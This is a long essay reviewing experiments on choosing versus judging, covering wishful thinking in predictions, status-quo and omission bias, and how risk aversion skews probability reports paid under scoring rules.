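The house-buying experiment, in which the people who chose did worse, is part of a larger study by Dimara, Bezerianos and Dragicevic, *Narratives in Crowdsourced Evaluation of Visualizations*. Dimara and Dragicevic also worked on the experiments with the team owners and the orphans, so the conflicting results don't come from competing research groups.

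The study mainly tested whether people recruited online do better with a chart when they know what it is about. Some participants did an abstract task, some worked with data that had a meaning, and some also read a backstory that cast them as an analyst or a decision maker. Giving the data a meaning didn't clearly make answers more accurate. It could make people more attentive and confident, though, and they found the task easier and more enjoyable. The backstories didn't appear to add to these benefits and may have made people less accurate.

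If any backstory can make people less accurate, a buyer's may reduce accuracy more than an agent's because it gives people more to imagine. Someone who pictures living in a house may distrust it if it seems too cheap for its size, or decide that a smaller one would be easier to clean. This is a guess, but it would explain why the buyers did worse even though the chart showed only price and size.

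The house experiment is the better test in one respect. Both groups knew what counted as a correct pick, whereas the two groups in the team-owner task may have understood "best" differently.

Some of the conflict could also arise because participants had to pick a house. Without the option to do nothing, the buyers couldn't improve their scores by being keener to act. If keenness to act was the main reason that people who chose did better on the team owner and orphan problems, there is no reason to expect the same advantage among house buyers. This doesn't explain why the buyers did worse than the agents. Dimara and colleagues call their findings preliminary, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on them.

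### Saying who will win or who is more likely to win

Psychologists have studied the second pair of questions for longer, because they are interested in wishful thinking, or desirability bias. Their usual method was a card game in which the experimenter tells participants how many cards in a deck are marked, gives them a reason to want a marked or an unmarked card, and asks them either to predict which kind they will draw or to estimate the chances. People who predict the card tend to name the one they want, while people who estimate the chances usually show little or no such bias.

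An earlier explanation, the biased-guessing account, is that the form of the answer causes this. If half of the cards are marked, someone who has to say "marked" or "unmarked" can only guess, and she may as well guess the card she wants. If she can answer on a scale from 0% to 100%, she can say 50% instead of guessing. If this account is right, a likelihood question that allows only two answers should produce as much wishful thinking as a prediction.

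Park and colleagues proposed a different explanation, which we can call the hunch account. They suggest that people understand "Who will win?" as leaving more room for a hunch, and "Who is more likely to win?" as asking for an assessment of the evidence. Hunches can then reflect other motives, such as wanting to feel good about the future or to show support for one's side. If this is right, the bias should depend on the question even when both questions have the same two possible answers.

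#### Do people hear a difference?

To test the first step, Park and colleagues asked 101 people to imagine that a coworker had a question about a close football game. In one version the coworker asked which team would win, and in the other which team was more likely to win. Participants rated both versions on a five-point scale from "definitely asking for an assessment" to "definitely asking for a hunch". The average rating was 3.34 for "would win" and 2.88 for "more likely to win".

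People see a difference between the wordings, but it is modest (d = 0.22), and it was larger among those who rated the prediction question first. In a follow-up, participants read about someone who said that the evidence favored one team but then chose the other. They found this more sensible when the person predicted that the other team would win than when the person said that it was more likely to win.

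These ratings don't show that the difference in meaning causes the bias. The evidence for that causal claim comes partly from earlier experiments, cited by Park and colleagues, in which people gave more optimistic forecasts when told to rely on hunches than when told to rely on statistics.

#### The basketball game

In the candy bar experiment, students chose their own team in 75.4% of predictions but only 48.9% of likelihood judgments. This gap came almost entirely from supporters of the white team, which had the ball but was a point behind when the video stopped. Most students who judged likelihood thought that the red team was more likely to win, so white supporters had to choose between the team they wanted and the team the evidence favored, while for red supporters these were the same. Only 31.1% of white supporters said that white was more likely to win, but 74.1% predicted that it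 would.

Each student was randomly assigned a question, so we can treat the two groups of white supporters as similar. The difference between their answers then implies that roughly 43 out of every 100 white supporters would predict a win for white but wouldn't say that white was more likely to win.

The two questions in this experiment differed in more than one word. The prediction question asked for "your prediction", while the likelihood question was impersonal and told students to give their "best assessment", a phrase that could easily discourage wishful thinking. To check, Park and colleagues asked another 53 people for a prediction in impersonal wording that also requested their "best assessment", and 77.3% named their own team. The follow-up was small and had no likelihood group of its own, but if the phrase had caused the earlier result, the figure should have been close to 50%.

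#### The race

For their next experiment, Park and colleagues used a Spartan Race, a long run with obstacles. They registered their predictions beforehand, which they hadn't done for the basketball game. Students saw still images of two athletes, one of whom led throughout while the other stayed close behind. Each student was paired with one of the athletes. If their athlete won, they would rate pictures of winners or animal memes. If he lost, they would have to write about a time they had lost something.

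The images stopped at the last obstacle. The analysis included 314 students in three groups. One group said which competitor would win, and another said which was more likely to win. The third answered the likelihood question on a six-point scale, from one athlete being "much more likely" to win to the other being "much more likely" to win. The researchers split this scale in half to compare all three groups.

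Of the students who predicted, 82.4% named their own athlete. The figure was 67.6% for students given the two-answer likelihood question and 64.7% for those given the six-point scale. These percentages combine students whose wishes agreed with the evidence and those whose wishes didn't, so the table separates the two groups. In both experiments, the underdog is the side that most people thought less likely to win.

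| Question | Underdog's supporters who named the underdog | Favorite's supporters who named the underdog | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball: who will win | 74.1% | 23.7% | 50.4 |
| Basketball: who is more likely to win | 31.1% | 29.5% | 1.6 |
| Race: who will win | 82.3% | 17.4% | 64.9 |
| Race: who is more likely to win, two answers | 44.2% | 15.3% | 28.9 |
| Race: who is more likely to win, six-point scale | 40.0% | 15.8% | 24.2 |

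The last column is the best measure of wishful thinking here. Everyone in an experiment saw the same game or race, so if wishes had no influence, the two kinds of supporter should have named the underdog equally often. Measuring the bias this way doesn't require knowing the true probability or assuming anything about attitudes to risk. In this respect the evidence is cleaner than the accuracy scores in the team-owner experiments, which depend on the risk-neutral benchmark.

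In the race, wishes also influenced likelihood judgments, though less than half as much as they influenced predictions. In the basketball game, they had almost no effect on likelihood judgments. Park and colleagues don't know why the results differed. They note that students in the race experiment generally knew in advance that they would have to make a prediction, so they may have looked at the images with their own athlete in mind. The prospect of a writing task might also have mattered more to students than a candy bar. Asking about likelihood therefore reduces wishful thinking but doesn't reliably remove it.

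#### The word "more"

The questions still differed in one way. "Which competitor is more likely to win?" contains the word "more", which might remind people that one athlete's chances go up only if the other's go down. Park and colleagues therefore added versions that asked which competitor "is likely to win". To save effort, they had every participant support the runner in second place, since earlier results had shown that the wording affected only his supporters.

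| Question | Named the runner in second place |
|---|---|
| Who will win | 66.3% |
| Who is more likely to win, two answers | 41.1% |
| Who is likely to win, two answers | 44.4% |
| Who is likely to win, six-point scale | 42.2% |

The predictions again differed from the answers to the other three versions, which were nearly the same as one another. The researchers excluded 126 of the 480 participants for forgetting which athlete was theirs or remembering too little about the race. These exclusions probably didn't create the gap, because each version lost about the same share of participants.

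This experiment alone can't distinguish wishful thinking from a general fondness for underdogs, because everyone supported the same athlete. People may enjoy predicting an upset even when they don't care who wins. The earlier race experiment makes this explanation unlikely. Supporters of the leader predicted that the other runner would win 17.4% of the time and judged him more likely to win 15.3% of the time, so asking for a prediction rather than a judgment of who was more likely to win substantially increased choices of the underdog only among his own supporters.

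### What the hunch account explains

The biased-guessing account can't explain these results as it stands. It attributes wishful thinking to having only two possible answers, but in all three experiments there was much less of it when people picked the likelier winner from the same two names. The six-point scale also didn't detectably reduce the bias compared with two answers. This comparison isn't conclusive, because each group in the race experiment had only about 100 people and the scale had no midpoint, so people who thought the athletes had equal chances still had to lean one way. A scale from 0% to 100% might reduce the bias further, but most of the difference appears without one.

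The hunch account fits better, but the evidence for it is incomplete. People rated the two questions less than half a point apart on a five-point scale, while the forecasts of underdog supporters differed by 22 to 43 percentage points. A small difference in meaning might have a large effect if many people want permission to name the side they favor. But nobody measured how much of a hunch each forecaster thought the question allowed, so we don't know whether those who read it that way were the ones who made hopeful predictions.

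The participants also had no reason to avoid wishful thinking, since their reward didn't depend on their forecast. They may have named their own side as a way of cheering, even if they knew it probably wouldn't win. In that case, their predictions didn't reflect distorted beliefs. Paying people a few dollars for a correct forecast would be a good way to test this, because a supporter who was only cheering should then name the likelier winner.

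Park and colleagues also gave the basketball viewers a task adapted from earlier work on whether people prepare as if the outcome they want is going to happen. The results followed the predictions very closely, which suggests that the viewers meant what they predicted. However, the viewers did this task after making their forecasts, and someone who has just predicted a win may want to act consistently with that prediction.

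The design shows fairly well that the bias arises after people have seen the evidence. Students watched the game or looked at the images before they knew which question they would have to answer, so the question can't have influenced what they noticed. It may have changed which moments they later recalled, or just which answer seemed acceptable. In a separate study, people who imagined making a prediction that conflicted with their own likelihood judgment found the conflict less odd when the prediction favored a team they liked, which fits the second possibility.

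The team-owner experiments differ in this respect. The instructions told participants, before they saw any questions, whether they would be making judgments or decisions, and each person then answered 18 questions of that kind. The task could have changed how they looked at the charts as well as which option they were willing to pick.

### Why commitment reduced one bias and increased another

In one experiment, people who had to commit themselves to an option were less likely to do nothing. People who had to commit themselves to an outcome became more prone to wishful thinking. Both results could occur because a more committal question gives more weight to a person's own motives, which sometimes agree with the evidence and sometimes don't.

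Park and colleagues mention a similar proposal by Sood and Forehand, who suggested in 2005 that choosing makes people think about themselves more than judging does. Someone choosing a product imagines using it, while someone rating it can be more detached. Similarly, a person predicting a race may think about her loyalty to a runner, and a person choosing for the orphans may think about what it would mean to leave them without help.

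In the basketball game and the race, people wanted to back their own side. This led the underdog's supporters away from the evidence but made little difference to the favorite's supporters, who would have named the favorite anyway. In the team-owner and orphan scenarios, people may have wanted to do something, which would have raised their scores because doing nothing was always a poor option. On this account, whether commitment makes people more or less accurate depends on whether the option they are drawn to is a good one.

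Nobody has tested this explanation, and the evidence is much stronger for the effect on predictions than for the effect on doing nothing. The effect on predictions is large and appeared in a basketball game and two race experiments. Two of these three studies followed registered plans. Park and colleagues also mention three earlier race experiments with broadly similar results. The effect on doing nothing comes from one experiment and could be due to chance, in which case only the effect on predictions needs explaining.

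Choosing a player at least resembles making a decision, unlike saying who will win. "Who will win?" may therefore increase wishful thinking because people answer it with a hunch, while "What do you choose?" may reduce inaction for an unrelated reason, such as people feeling that a team owner is supposed to buy players.

An experiment could separate these possibilities by giving people a reason to be attached to the current team, which they lacked in the team-owner task. For instance, they could first pick the original players. If the motives explanation is right, people asked "What do you choose?" should then keep the team as it is more often than people asked "What is the best option?" If people who choose simply like to act, they should still keep the team less often than people who judge.

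## Which task produces more status-quo bias, and why?

In the second team-owner experiment, the people who judged picked "do nothing" more often than the people who chose. Explanations that trace status-quo bias to a reluctance to act or a fear of regret predict the reverse, because only the people who chose had anything to act on or regret. Either judgments are more prone to the bias than these explanations imply, or people picked "do nothing" for some reason other than a preference for the current state.

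### Measuring the bias

A person who stays in her job may like it better than the alternatives. To find out whether people favor an option because it is the current one, Samuelson and Zeckhauser wrote neutral and status-quo versions of the same problems. Each of their 486 students saw only one version of each problem and answered on paper, without pay. In the neutral version of one problem, the student has just finished a degree and has two job offers. One comes from a prestigious East Coast college with a fair chance of tenure, the other from a less prestigious West Coast college with a good chance. In the status-quo versions, the student already works at one of these colleges and has an offer from the other.

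| The East Coast job is | Students who picked it |
|---|---|
| The current job | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| One of two new offers | 23 of 31 (74%) |
| An offer to someone with the West Coast job | 8 of 38 (21%) |

The bias is the difference between the rows, so measuring it doesn't require knowing which job is better. Calling the East Coast job the current one added only 6 points to its share, while calling the West Coast job the current one took 53 points away from the East Coast job. An option's share can't rise much when most people already choose it. Across all their problems, Samuelson and Zeckhauser found that an option's share as the status quo was about 17 points plus 0.83 times its share in the neutral version. By that formula, an option with a 50% share in the neutral version would get about 59% as the status quo, and one with a 10% share would get about 25%. The West Coast job rose from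 26% to 79%, so the effect in this problem was unusually large.

Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated two of the problems with 311 people recruited online and four with another 316. They found the bias again in the job problem and in problems about splitting a road-safety budget and investing an inheritance, but hardly at all in one about the color of a new car. They suggest that changing the color costs nothing and holds no surprises, whereas people considering the job problem may worry about the cost of moving house or about the new workplace. If so, this method partly measures ordinary caution about facts that the problem leaves out.

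### Losses or reluctance to act

Loss aversion is a common explanation of status-quo bias. Leaving the East Coast job means losing prestige and gaining security, and if losses count for about twice as much as gains, staying looks better even when the jobs are equally good.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser think loss aversion can't be the only cause of status-quo bias, because the bias also appeared in problems that mentioned no gains or losses. In one problem, students leased aircraft for an airline in each of two years and could change the fleet at no cost. Among students who saw a bad economic forecast in the first year, 43% leased the larger fleet, compared with 57% of those who saw a bad forecast in the second year, after a good one. The groups had only 23 and 28 students, so the gap could be chance. Students who gave up four aircraft may also have felt a loss, even though the problem didn't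 call it one.

Loss aversion doesn't explain why judges would keep the current team more often than choosers. The current team is the natural starting point for both, so both should lean towards keeping it. If anything, choosers should lean further, because people probably mind their own losses more than a stranger's.

In all these problems, keeping the current state also meant taking no action. Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-quo and omission bias*, separated inaction from keeping the current state by using stories in which things change unless someone objects. In their first experiment, 20 people ranked how bad four investors would feel after missing out on $1,200. Paul considered switching shares but didn't, and George switched. Frank let his manager switch his shares, while Henry objected to a switch and kept his. If people mainly regret change, Frank should feel worse than Henry.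 Over this and four similar stories, 14 participants usually thought the person in Henry's position would feel worse than the person in Frank's, and 4 usually thought the opposite.

The second experiment gave 50 people choices between options that were each better in one respect, such as an insurance policy with a lower deductible and one that covered a larger share of the bill. When two versions of a choice differed only in which option required action, 72% of the changes in people's choices between versions favored inaction. When the versions differed only in which option was the current one, 51% of the changes favored the current state, which is about chance.

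People may still be attached to the current state, apart from any preference for inaction. When both options required action, 62% of the changes favored the current one. In *Reference points and omission bias*, Baron and Ritov (1994) later found a status-quo bias that didn't depend on omission bias, and they report that Schweitzer had found both biases.

Omission bias can lead people to choose the greater risk. Baron and Ritov describe an experiment in which people imagined that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying of flu. A vaccine would prevent the flu but could itself kill. Most people would accept the vaccine only if its risk was well below 9 in 10,000, and the average limit in this group was about 5 in 10,000. On average, they would leave their child with about twice the risk of death rather than cause a death by vaccinating.

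Ritov and Baron's third experiment comes close to comparing judging with deciding. In a matching task, participants filled in the value that made two options equally good, and telling them that one option was the current one didn't change their answers. When they chose between the options, they favored inaction, even if it meant change. Ritov and Baron conclude that status-quo bias depends partly on action, since matching doesn't involve any. On this evidence, choices should show more of the bias than judgments, although matching and choosing also differ in response mode.

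A numerical answer can show status-quo bias when it is the price someone puts on taking an action. Samuelson and Zeckhauser asked students to imagine running a consulting firm and say what change in rent would make them willing to move offices. Students in the older building would pay an average of 10% more to move to the better one, while those in the better building wanted a 22% cut to move to the older one, with both percentages measured against the same rent.

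People can also show omission bias when they only judge what someone else does. In another experiment that Baron and Ritov describe, a tennis player called John knows that his opponent is allergic to an ingredient in a restaurant's salad dressing. In one ending, John recommends the dressing. In the other, the opponent orders it before John can speak, and John says nothing. Of 33 participants, 10 thought John behaved worse when he recommended it, and none thought he behaved worse when he said nothing. Similarly, someone asked what is best for a team owner could blame the owner more for a failed purchase than for a missed opportunity. Omission bias therefore doesn't clearly predict which of the two groups will more often choose to do nothing.

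### Weak preferences

Gal (2006), in *A psychological law of inertia and the illusion of loss aversion*, argues that loss aversion isn't needed to explain status-quo bias. Gal argues that people change things only if they have a motive to, and an option that is just as good as the current one doesn't give them a motive. Gal asked 110 students to imagine owning a quarter minted in Denver or Philadelphia and to say whether they would swap it for one from the other city if the swap took almost no effort. More than 85% said they would keep their coin. Loss aversion doesn't explain this, since nobody loses anything by swapping quarters.

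Exact ties are rare outside such experiments, but Gal thinks people's preferences are vague enough to produce something similar. If a mug feels worth between $3 and $7, its owner has no clear reason to sell it for $5, nor does anyone else have a clear reason to buy it at that price. This fits Samuelson and Zeckhauser's finding that the bias is weaker when people have a strong preference, although loss aversion predicts that too. The coin experiment also shows inertia only where people lose nothing by it, whereas keeping a team that earns 9.9 instead of buying a player worth 28 is usually a mistake.

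Gal's account could explain why judges more often favored doing nothing. A person with no stake in the team may have weaker preferences among the players, and so less reason to recommend a change. Nobody measured the strength of participants' preferences, so this is a guess.

### Known and unknown odds

Ownership can reverse the usual preference for known odds over unknown ones. *Ambiguity seeking as a result of the status quo bias* (Roca, Hogarth and Maule, 2006) reports three experiments in which people who held an option with unknown odds preferred to keep it rather than exchange it for one with known odds. The result appeared with and without financial incentives.

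Maltz and Romagnoli (2015), in *The Effect of Ambiguity on Status Quo Bias*, tested all four combinations of known and unknown odds with 143 students at New York University. Their main gamble paid $10 if a white chip came out of a bag and $4 if a black one did. Bags with known odds held 50 chips of each color, while two digits of a stock index determined the mixture in the others. Students first chose between the main gamble and each of 15 others. They then received the main gamble and decided whether to keep it or swap it for each of the same 15. The experimenters paid them for one choice picked at random. The table shows how much more often students picked the main gamble when they owned it.

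| | Other gamble has known odds | Other gamble has unknown odds |
|---|---|---|
| Own gamble has known odds | 4 points | 12 points |
| Own gamble has unknown odds | 10 points | 1 point |

Only the 10-point and 12-point effects were statistically significant. Loss aversion predicts a bias in all four cells, and theories that attribute the bias to unknown odds also predict one in the bottom right cell. Maltz and Romagnoli suggest instead that people stick with what they have when the alternative is of a different kind.

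Some of these differences are uncertain because each cell had only about 36 students. The published p-values imply a margin of error of about 7 points on either side of the 4-point and 10-point effects, so those two effects may not differ. The effect averaged 11 points in the two mixed cells and 2.5 in the other two. That 8.5-point gap has a margin of roughly 7 points, so it is better supported than most of the single comparisons.

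In the team-owner experiments, the same kind of chart showed the odds for every option. If similarity weakens the bias, attachment to the current team should have been weak in both groups. But doing nothing was the only option that didn't involve hiring somebody, and people may have responded to that difference instead.

### Difficult tasks

Oral and colleagues suggest that judges more often did nothing because their task was hard, citing research showing that people fall back on the status quo when a choice is difficult. But the people who chose had the same charts and the same arithmetic, so difficulty can explain a gap between the groups only if the judges found the task harder or gave up sooner. The researchers also suggest that feeling accountable pushed the choosers to act, and that explanation doesn't have this problem.

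Pilli and Nallur (2025), in *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making*, tested whether mental effort strengthens status-quo bias. A chatbot presented 756 people with one of three problems adapted from Samuelson and Zeckhauser. Before the problem, some people answered easy yes-or-no questions, while others compared properties or similar items by doing sums in their heads and memorizing the results. People rated the conversation with the sums as much more demanding.

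The table gives the size of the bias as Cohen's h, a measure of the gap between two percentages. An h of 0.2 is about the gap between 50% and 60%, and 0.5 is about the gap between 50% and 74%. Brackets show 95% intervals.

| Problem | After the easy conversation | After the demanding conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Road-safety budget | 0.72 (−0.13 to 1.58) | 0.80 (0.07 to 1.53) |
| Investments | −0.06 (−0.78 to 0.67) | 0.24 (−0.57 to 1.06) |
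| College jobs | 0.20 (−0.42 to 0.82) | 0.25 (−0.38 to 0.88) |

Pilli and Nallur emphasize that only the interval for the budget problem after the demanding conversation excludes zero. But the bias in the budget problem was statistically significant after both conversations (p = 0.002 and p = 0.001), with similar odds ratios of 6.1 after the easy conversation and 5.7 after the demanding one. The budget results therefore don't show that effort matters.

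Each figure compares two groups of only 36 to 42 people. The bias was larger after the demanding conversation in all three problems, by an average of 0.14. By the usual formula, this average has a margin of error of about 0.36, so the true effect of effort could be zero or fairly large. The conversation came before the choice, which was equally simple for everyone. The experiment therefore tests whether people favor the status quo when their minds are tired or occupied, not whether they do so when the options are hard to compare.

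### What the do-nothing picks measured

Oral and colleagues did not include a neutral version in which a fifth player had the do-nothing option's odds and payoffs, so their count of do-nothing picks doesn't separate the appeal of the current state from that of the option's other features. Besides keeping the current state, doing nothing was the inactive choice, the only free choice and the one least likely to succeed.

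Judges may have preferred doing nothing because it was free. People may be more careful with money when they advise someone else than when they imagine spending their own.

The low chance of success is a less promising explanation. If the choosers had avoided doing nothing because they paid more attention to the odds, they should also have picked the safe option more often than the judges did, but the two groups picked it about equally often.

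Carelessness would have a similar effect to status-quo bias, because someone who picks at random among five options does nothing a fifth of the time. If the judges guessed more often, they would have done nothing more often without preferring it, but they would also have picked the other poor options more often. The public data could show whether they did.

Some changes to the scenario would separate these explanations:

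| Change to the scenario | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Replace "do nothing" with a fifth player who has the same odds and payoffs | Whether people respond to the label or to the numbers |
| Have the team's agent buy a player tomorrow unless the owner objects | Whether people favor the current team or inaction |
| Charge a fee for keeping the current team | Whether people favor the free option |
| Vary the current team's chance of success, so that it is sometimes the highest | Whether people are responding to the odds |

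The agent is adapted from Ritov and Baron's stories. If the judges let the purchase go through more often than the choosers do, the judges favor inaction. If they object more often, they favor the current team.

Such an experiment would need about 3,100 people to detect that the gap between judges and choosers is 0.2 standard deviations larger in one version of the scenario than in another, if each person sees only one version. That is four times as many as it would need to detect a gap of 0.2 standard deviations in a single version. Showing everyone both versions would reduce the number considerably, but people might notice what had changed.

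### Looking for the bias in probability estimates

Someone who estimates that a player has a 60% chance of success isn't choosing whether to keep or change anything, so her estimate can't show a preference for the current state. It can still be biased against change, but only by understating the change's chance of success or its benefits.

Whether an underestimate matters depends on the choice it implies. In the smaller team example, buying the middling player is worth 80p − 20, where p is his chance of success, and doing nothing is worth 9.9, so buying him is better if p is above about 37%. His true chance is 60%. An estimate of 45% is much too low but still implies buying him, while an estimate of 35% implies keeping the current team.

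An experimenter could test whether the status quo caused the understatement by telling half the participants that player A is already on the team and the other half that player B is, then asking everyone to estimate both players' chances. If the status quo has no influence, the two groups' average estimates should match. Two more groups could be given the same information and asked to choose between the players. Any bias in the choices implied by the estimates would come from people's beliefs, and any additional bias in the real choices would come from something else, such as reluctance to act.

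Samuelson and Zeckhauser came close to the first half of this design. Students played a water commissioner dividing a scarce supply between a town and its farmers. They read that the previous commissioner had given the town 100,000, 200,000 or 300,000 acre-feet in an earlier drought, and on average they gave it 153,000, 183,000 and 200,000 respectively. Across this range, the average rose by about a quarter as much as the earlier figure. But the students were deciding how much water to give, not forecasting how much the town would need, so the effect may not apply to beliefs.

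A liking for the old team probably didn't cause the low estimates in the fantasy sports experiment, although they look like this kind of understatement. The estimates were too close to 50%, the answer for a player who makes no difference, and people often estimate probabilities too close to 50% whatever the subject. Including players who make the team worse would distinguish the two explanations. People who shift every answer towards 50% would understate both the harm and the benefit, while people attached to the old team would understate the benefit and exaggerate the harm.

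### Acting too readily

People don't always favor the status quo. The fantasy sports participants, for example, bought players too early when scores varied widely. Oral and colleagues mention that some participants in the alpaca experiment kept sending blankets whatever the forecast.

Anticipated feelings can favor action as well as inaction. Baron and Ritov asked 62 students to compare two investors who made the same profit, one by switching shares and the other by keeping them. When the option not taken would have earned more, 42 students thought the investor who kept the shares felt better. When it would have earned less, 24 thought so and 36 thought the investor who switched felt better. The 36-to-24 split could be due to chance, but a person who expects a purchase to succeed may look forward to the credit more than she fears the blame.

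The neutral version with a fifth player would measure any lean toward or away from doing nothing. Suppose participants in that version pick the fifth player on 12% of questions, while judges do nothing on 12% and choosers on 8%. The judges would then have no status-quo bias, and the gap between the groups would come from choosers being too keen to act.

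## Does risk aversion affect choices only, or probability estimates too?

When an experimenter pays for accurate probability estimates, each estimate becomes a bet, and a risk-averse person has a reason to shade it. Otherwise, the simplest view is that risk aversion is part of people's preferences, so it should influence their choices but not their estimates. For example, a poor team owner may buy the safe player and a rich one the middling player, although both read the same 60% off the same chart. The role of risk aversion in choices is also in doubt, because people make choices that look risk averse even when no risk is involved.

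### How payment turns an estimate into a bet

Economists often pay people for accurate probability reports so that they take the task seriously. Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele (2014), in *A Penny for Your Thoughts*, trace this practice to Frank Ramsey's idea in 1926 that the best way to measure beliefs is to offer people bets. The best-known payment scheme is the quadratic scoring rule. A person reports a probability r that an event will happen, and then earns

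$$1-(1-r)^2 \ \text{ if it happens,} \qquad 1-r^2 \ \text{ if it doesn't.}$$

If the maximum payment is $100, a report of 100% earns either $100 or nothing, a report of 75% earns $93.75 or $43.75, and a report of 50% earns $75 whatever happens.

Raising the report r a little increases the payment for the event happening at a rate of 2(1 − r) and reduces the payment for it not happening at a rate of 2r. A risk-neutral person who believes the probability is p therefore raises her report until p(1 − r) = (1 − p)r, which happens when r equals p. Reporting her true belief earns her the most on average, which makes this a proper scoring rule.

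A risk-averse person also cares about how much an extra dollar is worth to her in each case. Once her report passes 50%, she earns more if the event happens than if it doesn't, so an extra dollar is worth less to her when it happens. She therefore stops raising her report too early. If u′(x) is the value of a little more money to someone who has earned x, her best report satisfies

$$\frac{r}{1-r} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{u'\left(1-(1-r)^2\right)}{u'\left(1-r^2\right)}$$

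With square-root utility, u′(x) is proportional to 1/√x, and the equation becomes

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{r}{1-r}\sqrt{\frac{1-(1-r)^2}{1-r^2}}$$

If r is 0.737, the first fraction on the right is 2.80 and the square root is 1.43. Their product is 4, the odds of an event with an 80% chance. Someone with square-root utility who believes an event is 80% likely should therefore report about 74%.

| What she believes | 20% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
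|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What she should report | 26% | 50% | 58% | 65% | 74% | 83% |

With a maximum payment of $100, reporting 74% instead of 80% costs her $2.76 if the event happens and earns her $9.24 more if it doesn't. The lower report reduces her average earnings by only 36 cents, since the average loss from misreporting is (p − r)² times the maximum. *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries* (Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout, 2012) gives a similar example in which a person who believes 70% should report 66%.

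The table shows that risk aversion pulls people's reports towards 50% from both sides, rather than making them pessimistic, because a report of 50% earns the same amount whatever happens. In Kale and colleagues' log-odds model of their participants' estimates, the person in the table would have a slope of about 0.75, even if she read every chart perfectly. Their participants' estimates were also too close to 50%, but they weren't paid for accuracy, so risk aversion can't be the reason.

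Some experimenters have argued that risk aversion doesn't matter much here because few participants report exactly 50%. In *Estimating Subjective Probabilities*, Andersen, Fountain and colleagues (2010) reply that only extreme risk aversion would lead someone to report exactly 50%. The person in the table never reports 50% unless she believes it, but most of her other reports differ from her beliefs by five to seven points.

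The direction of the distortion depends on the scoring rule. A linear rule pays r if the event happens and 1 − r if it doesn't. A risk-neutral person who thinks an event is 60% likely should report 100%, because every extra point raises her average earnings. Someone with square-root utility and a belief of 80% should report 94% under the linear rule and 74% under the quadratic one, so an experimenter who took both reports at face value would wrongly conclude that her belief had changed.

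### Correcting for risk aversion

One remedy is to measure how each person distorts probabilities that she knows. Andersen and colleagues describe a method of this kind by Offerman, Sonnemans, van de Kuilen and Wakker (2009). If someone reports 74% for a known chance of 80%, the researcher treats her later reports of 74% about uncertain events as 80%. The method doesn't need a theory of why her reports are off. But it assumes that she distorts unknown probabilities the same way as known ones, and it requires the same people to do both tasks with the same incentives.

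Andersen and colleagues instead estimate beliefs and risk attitudes together. Their 140 participants chose between lotteries with known odds and also reported probabilities for money, with prizes from $0 to $100 in both tasks. They then used a statistical model to find the beliefs and the degree of risk aversion that best explained all of the answers. Suppose someone reports 67% under the quadratic rule. Her belief is 67% if she is risk neutral and about 72% if she has square-root utility. If her lottery choices show only that her risk aversion lies between these two, the method can place her belief only between 67% and 72%. In their experiment, the beliefs they inferred when they assumed risk neutrality were very different from those they inferred when they measured risk aversion. This method is more flexible than the one by Offerman and colleagues, because the lottery choices can come from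 different people in the same population. However, it assumes that people are equally risk averse in both tasks.

A third remedy is to reward people with chances of winning a prize. Harrison and colleagues describe a version with a $50 prize in which participants report the probability that a ball drawn from a cage is red. Someone who reports 30% gets 51 points if the ball is red and 91 if it is white, and each point adds a 1% chance of winning the prize. The participant ends up with either $50 or nothing, so her attitude to amounts in between doesn't matter. She should maximize her chance of winning, which she does by reporting the probability she believes. This also holds for people who overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, provided that they prefer a larger chance to a smaller one and correctly combine the chance of each color with the chance of the prize.

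Harrison and colleagues found that paying people this way shifted their reports in the direction expected if risk aversion had been distorting them. The average report also matched the beliefs they inferred for people paid in dollars after adjusting for risk aversion. They cite an experiment by Hossain and Okui in which people knew the true probabilities and paying them in chances brought their reports closer to those probabilities. That is stronger evidence because the researchers could compare each report with the right answer.

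But this payment scheme is complicated, and explaining it can create a new bias. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, found that people who received information about the incentives reported less truthfully than people who didn't, and that their false reports leaned towards the middle of the scale. When the researchers let people choose among the pairs of lotteries that the scheme offers, most didn't pick the one that was best for them in theory. Since misunderstanding the scheme and disliking risk both pull reports towards 50%, a researcher can't tell which one caused reports to bunch there. Correcting only for risk aversion would miss the bias from misunderstanding, while the method by Offerman and colleagues would correct for both if people misunderstood the scheme in the same way throughout.

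Researchers can sometimes avoid this problem. Schlag and colleagues note that if an experimenter only wants to know which outcome someone thinks is most likely, a fixed prize for naming the right one works whatever the person's attitude to risk. This would suit the basketball and race forecasts. In chart experiments, the researcher usually knows the true probability and could pay a fixed prize for any estimate within, say, five percentage points of it. Participants would then have no safer answer to give than their best estimate.

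### Risk aversion without risk

In *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) tested whether cautious choices reveal a dislike of risk. He removed the risk and kept the arithmetic. Participants put a dollar value on sets of 100 boxes. In one task, 90 boxes contained $25 and 10 contained nothing. In the lottery version, a participant received the contents of one random box. In the riskless version, which Oprea calls a mirror, the participant received the total divided by 100, or $22.50 for certain. Valuing this mirror at anything other than $22.50 is a mistake, however much someone dislikes risk.

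The 184 people in the main experiment valued both versions of 12 such tasks. As is usual with lotteries, on average they overvalued small chances of a gain, undervalued large ones, and did the opposite for losses. This pattern was 97% as strong with the mirrors. Loss aversion was 80% as strong, although participants who behaved as if they were loss averse couldn't lose money on a mirror. People who showed these patterns more strongly with lotteries also tended to do so with mirrors (a correlation of 0.62). Oprea concludes that much of what looks like a taste for or against risk comes from the difficulty of valuing lotteries.

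Another version used university students, more training and stakes five times as high. The main pattern was 82% as strong in the mirrors, and loss aversion was 54% as strong. Greater effort or skill therefore removed some of the mistakes, but many remained.

#### Did people understand the task?

Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in a comment on Oprea's paper, argue that the mirrors mostly confused people. Three quarters of participants got at least one comprehension question wrong. The median participant among those who got every question right valued the mirrors correctly and the lotteries in the usual way. Simonsohn adds on the blog Data Colada that 21% of Oprea's participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 more than a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments.

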